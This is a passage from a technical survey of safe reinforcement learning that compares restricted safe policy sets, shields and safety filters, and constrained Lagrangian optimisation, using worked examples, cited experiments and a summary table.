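The loss grows with the number of places where the agent could use the allowed risk. With ten equally likely branches and a threshold of 0.1, the best policy takes the fatal action in one branch. A designer who spreads the risk evenly allows each fatal action with probability 0.1, and if only one of them gives any reward, the agent loses 90% of the possible reward. The loss depends only on the differences between rewards, so in the two-branch example, a designer who knows that both rewards lie between 3 and 5 can lose at most 0.5.

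The loss in performance varies from task to task. In the experiments of Junges and colleagues, restricting learning to the first safe set did not increase the cost on the janitor task but more than doubled it on the larger explorer task.

### Three ways to recover the loss

The agent can try several safe sets in turn. In the two-branch example, it might start with the set that allows the fatal action on the left. After two runs on average, it randomly ends up on the left, where it earns 3 and fails. The second set allows the fatal action on the right, and learning its reward takes another two runs on average and another failure. No run exceeds the threshold, but the agent has to fail twice to find out which set is better. The designer also has to know the transition probabilities and spend time computing the sets. On a line-following task with 625 states, computing the first set took 304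 seconds and computing eight took 738. Using eight sets instead of one lowered the cost from 968.2 to 966.7, close to the optimum of 966.0.

A risk budget avoids the need for several sets, because the agent can assign all the risk to the right branch once it knows the rewards. But the agent has more to learn, since in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* it picks a budget for each possible next state as well as an action or a mixture of two actions. Mixtures of three or more are unnecessary, for much the same reason that one cost limit requires randomness in at most one state. With five actions, as in PAC-MAN, the network chooses among 25 ordered pairs. Even so, the shielded agents converged within 100,000 steps on every task.

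The designer must also know the probabilities that matter for safety. *ProSh* (Hamel-de le Court and colleagues) replaces these probabilities with a learned estimate of future cost. If this estimate is off by up to $\Delta$, the safety guarantee loosens by $\gamma\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is $99\Delta$ when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99. More data reduce the error, but the guarantee gives little protection early in learning.

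Constrained optimisation needs no model. If each failure counts as 1 and the limit is an average of 0.5 per run, any Lagrange multiplier between 3 and 5 leads to the best policy within the limit, because the agent avoids the fatal action on the left but still takes it on the right. Suppose the multiplier starts at 0.1, the step size is 1, and the learner picks the best policy for each value of the multiplier. For the first six rounds, the agent takes both fatal actions and the multiplier rises by 0.5 per round. At 3.1, the agent gives up the fatal action on the left and the multiplier stops changing. If each round takes 1,000 runs to estimate the failure rate, the agent has failed 6,000 times by then, twice as often as the limit allows.

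### Why a threshold of zero avoids this price

For a safety property with a threshold of zero, the maximally permissive set contains every policy that never fails. The policy regret is then zero for every reward function, so the designer loses nothing by computing the set first. Oh and colleagues proved that this also holds for perfect filters with continuous actions. The exception is a liveness property, for which Wen and colleagues measured a clear loss.

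In the two-branch example, zero tolerance earns 2.5 less than the best policy with a threshold of 0.5. But a designer who insisted on zero tolerance would lose the same amount even if they knew the rewards from the start.

How much a zero-tolerance shield interferes depends on what the agent was trained to do. In the corridor model of Heck and colleagues, the classical shield allowed only 2% of the choices of an agent trained to maximise reward. In their model of a battery-powered device, it allowed 98% of the choices of an agent trained to be cautious, though neither figure measures lost reward.

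### Rewards the agent never sees

An agent confined to a safe set can't learn the rewards of actions the set excludes. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 10 and the set allows the fatal action only on the left. The agent learns that this action gives a reward of 3. The fatal action on the right could give any reward from 0 to 10, so the restriction may lose anywhere from nothing to 3.5 in reward per run. More training in the same set doesn't narrow this range, so Junges and colleagues have to rely on the designer's bounds for actions the agent hasn't tried.

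With the maximal set for zero tolerance, the missing rewards don't affect the choice among safe policies, because no safe policy would collect them. But they matter to a designer deciding whether to accept a small risk. The drone that never flies high can't measure how much time the high route would save, so the designer has to get this from a simulator or some other source.

The agent also may not learn to avoid danger on its own. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents learned to play a version of Snake. When the shield was off during play, agents that had trained with it broke the safety rule more often than agents that had trained without it. Telling the agents during training which actions were unsafe reduced this problem.

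### One safe set for many objectives

A safe set depends on the dynamics and the safety rules but not on the reward, so a designer can compute it once and use it for every later objective. By contrast, a multiplier tuned for one objective can be wrong for the next. If the rewards in the two-branch example change from 3 and 5 to 30 and 50, an agent with a multiplier of 4 takes both fatal actions again. If the multiplier rises by 0.5 per round, it takes more than 50 rounds to become large enough to deter even one of them, and the agent fails in every run until then.

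A fixed penalty has the same problem, even if the designer can set a different one for each action. With rewards of 3 on the left and 5 on the right, the penalty on the right must be at most 5, or the agent gives up the better fatal action. With rewards of 50 on the left and 30 on the right, it must be at least 30, or the agent takes both. No penalty satisfies both conditions. Lindner and colleagues prove more generally that there may be no single penalty that works for several objectives.

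They propose instead to learn a safe set from demonstrations. The demonstrators all obey the same safety rules but pursue different objectives, and the program knows neither the rules nor the objectives. It works in three steps:

1. For each demonstration, compute how much of each relevant feature it accumulates on average, such as time spent close to other cars.
2. Form all weighted averages of these totals. If each demonstration keeps its expected costs within the limits, so does every weighted average.
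3. For a new reward function, use constrained optimisation to find the best policy whose totals lie in this set.

In the two-branch example, suppose one demonstrator takes the fatal action only on the left, another only on the right, and a third never. Their weighted averages then include every policy whose two fatal probabilities add up to at most 1, which is the whole safe set. The best safe policy remains available for any reward, because the rule limits the total risk but not how it is divided between the branches. The earlier loss from fixing the set before the reward was known came from setting a separate limit for each branch. However, the learner has to find a policy that obeys the limit on the total, and constrained optimisation may violate that limit during the search.

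With too few demonstrations, the learned set is still safe but may be much too small. Lindner and colleagues prove that the regret shrinks to zero as demonstrations accumulate, if the demonstrators act optimally and their objectives come from the same distribution as the new one. Their bound is very conservative. In the example, where the safe set is a triangle, it requires 244 demonstrations for 95% confidence of no regret, although three suitable ones are enough. In a driving simulation, the learned constraints also led to safe behaviour on new tasks.

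Another approach is to explore safely before the objective is known. In *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022), the agent starts from a policy known to be safe and learns the dynamics without seeing rewards. It must then be able to compute a nearly optimal policy for any reward function, even under a new safety constraint, without exploring further. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) studies a similar problem but allows small violations during exploration. Both assume that someone eventually supplies the whole reward function, whereas an agent that discovers rewards only by acting still has to visit the places where they occur.

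In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) train one agent, the guide, to explore safely before the real task is known, in a laboratory where accidents are acceptable. Once the task is known, a second agent, the student, learns it where accidents are no longer acceptable. The student imitates the guide while the student is still unreliable, and the guide's influence fades as training progresses. In their tests, the student learned the task faster with the guide's help.

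Learned safety filters can also serve several tasks, though with weaker protection. *CrossSafe* (2026) tested one filtering method on five tasks with each of five robot types. The table shows average collision rates for robot types used in the filter's training.

| Robot | Collision rate without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Aloha-AgileX | 66.4% | 13.3% |
| ARX-X5 | 75.2% | 42.5% |
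| Piper | 51.6% | 29.3% |
| Franka-Panda | 66.0% | 57.1% |
| UR5-WSG | 61.2% | 56.9% |

The filter reduced collisions in 21 of the 25 combinations of task and robot. When the researchers left a robot type out of the filter's training, the collision rate on that type still fell by 14.3 percentage points on average. The experiment shows that a filter can transfer to other tasks, but it doesn't show that the filter makes robots safe, because most of these robots continued to collide often.

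A filter designed without knowledge of the task can also interfere with it. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) warns that the robot may deadlock when safety and the task conflict strongly. For example, a policy might keep steering the robot towards a gap that the filter blocks as too narrow, without ever trying another route. A policy trained with the filter on, as in *FAITH*, can adapt to it.

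### An objective can use up all the permitted risk

A threshold limits the probability of failure but doesn't weigh failure against reward. If the fatal actions in the two-branch example gave rewards of only 0.03 and 0.05, the best policy would still fail in half of its runs, for an average gain of 0.025.

The tests by Heck and colleagues show the same tendency. On the larger drone task, the reward-maximising agent's failure probability equalled the offline shield's threshold, both at 0.05 and at 0.2. The cautious agent failed with probability 0.004 at both thresholds. With a threshold of 0.2, a new objective could therefore make failures fifty times as frequent as the cautious agent's without breaking the guarantee. A designer who had watched only the cautious agent might miss this and conclude that the threshold is very safe in practice.

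The designer should therefore choose a threshold that would be acceptable even if the agent took all the risk it allows. Subtracting a penalty for failure from the reward inside the safe set also helps. With a penalty of 4, the agent would still take the fatal action with a reward of 5 but not the one with a reward of 0.05. If the penalty is too small, the threshold still limits the damage.

### Experiments that compare the families

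*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) compares a learned shield with penalties and a Lagrangian method on the same tasks. A simulated car has to cross a town without hitting pedestrians, who block the shortest route in half of the runs. The agent chooses options, which are courses of action that last several steps. Each option here drives the car to the next crossing in one of four directions.

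The shield estimates the probability $\sigma_o(s)$ that the whole of option $o$ is safe from state $s$:

$$\sigma_o(s) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,\sigma(s,a)\,\bigl(\beta(s') + (1-\beta(s'))\,\sigma_o(s')\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $\sigma(s,a)$ is the probability that the next step is safe, and $\beta(s')$ is the probability that the option ends when the agent reaches $s'$. The program calculates $\sigma(s,a)$ from sensor readings and written rules. The agent learns $\sigma_o$ from experience, without a model of the dynamics. Since the formula contains no rewards, the agent could reuse the same estimates for another objective.

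The shield multiplies the agent's probability of choosing each option by that option's estimated safety, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the agent is equally likely to choose either of two options, which are safe with probability 0.9 and 0.1. With the shield, it chooses the second option 10% of the time. Its probability of an unsafe choice falls from 50% to 18%, but the shield doesn't guarantee that this probability stays below any set threshold.

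On the smaller map, the car sometimes repeated its previous move instead of making the one the agent chose. All the methods learned nearly optimal routes there. With a shield trained in advance, the agent had 99% fewer violations than with either penalties or the Lagrangian method. When the shield learned alongside the agent, the reduction was about 80%. On the larger map, the shield that learned alongside the agent reduced violations by 83% compared with the Lagrangian method. An agent whose shield looked only one step ahead had few violations there but never learned to reach the goal. These results come from ten training runs per method. The shield trained in advance needed separate driving data, and the comparison presumably leaves out any violations that occurred while collecting it.

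*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) compared a shield based on a learned model with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. The shielded agent had some safety violations early in training but none once the model was accurate enough. The policy was still unsafe without the shield at the end of training, so the designer couldn't have safely removed it.

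These experiments support the use of shields, but both come from researchers proposing a new shield. In the first, the shield was also given written safety rules and error-free sensors.

### The three families side by side

The losses of reward in the table are relative to the best policy that meets the same safety requirement.

| | Restricted set of policies | Shield or safety filter | Constrained optimisation |
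|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge needed | All possible moves, and their probabilities if the threshold is above zero | The same, but only for the parts of the environment that affect safety; some shields learn these from data | A cost signal and a limit |
| Kind of guarantee | Every policy in the set meets the threshold | No failures, a bound per run, or only a check on each action, depending on the shield | A limit on average cost, often only approximate |
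| Safety during learning | From the first run | From the first run if the designer computes the shield in advance from a correct model | Usually violations at first, unless the agent starts from a known safe policy |
| Possible loss of reward | None for safety properties with a threshold of zero; otherwise it can be most of the reward | None with a perfect zero-tolerance filter or an exact risk budget; otherwise it depends on the shield | None in theory, but algorithms often fall well short |
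| Scale | Up to about 100,000 states, though some models with a few hundred are already slow | About 100,000 states for exact calculations; more with a short horizon or learned filters | Robots with about 100 continuous measurements |
| When the objective changes | The set remains safe, but it may exclude the new best policy | The shield remains safe, but it may block more useful actions or let the agent take more of the permitted risk | The agent has to learn again and may exceed the limit while it does |
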